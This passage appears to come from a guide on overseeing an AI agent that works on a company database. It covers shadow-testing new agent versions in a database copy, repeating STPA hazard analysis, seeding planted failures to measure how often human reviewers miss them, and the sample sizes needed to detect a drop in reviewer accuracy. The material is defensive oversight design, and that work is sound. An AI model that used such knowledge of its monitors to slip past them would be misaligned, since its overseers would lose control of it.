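Before involving any employees, the company can run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks in a copy of the database and compare their requests. If the new version produces a harmful command that no rule covers, the company can repeat STPA for that command. If a ban now blocks mostly harmless requests, the company can narrow it before people learn to ignore it.

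Next, the company needs to test employees with both old and new failures. The old ones show whether employees still follow the existing rules, and the new ones show whether the rules still cover what can go wrong. Planted errors may not resemble real ones, as Litvak acknowledges of the test of AI reviewers, so the company should keep adding examples from its own log.

Suppose 20 employees each handle about 200 requests a week, and the company adds three seeded failures to each person's work each week. If they catch all 60 in the first week after an update, the miss rate is probably below 5%. Detecting a change takes longer, because the company needs about 140 seeded failures before the update and another 140 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has risen from 5% to 15%. Each set would take a little over two weeks. While collecting the second set, the company could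 keep the new version away from live data or require a second person to approve its deletions.
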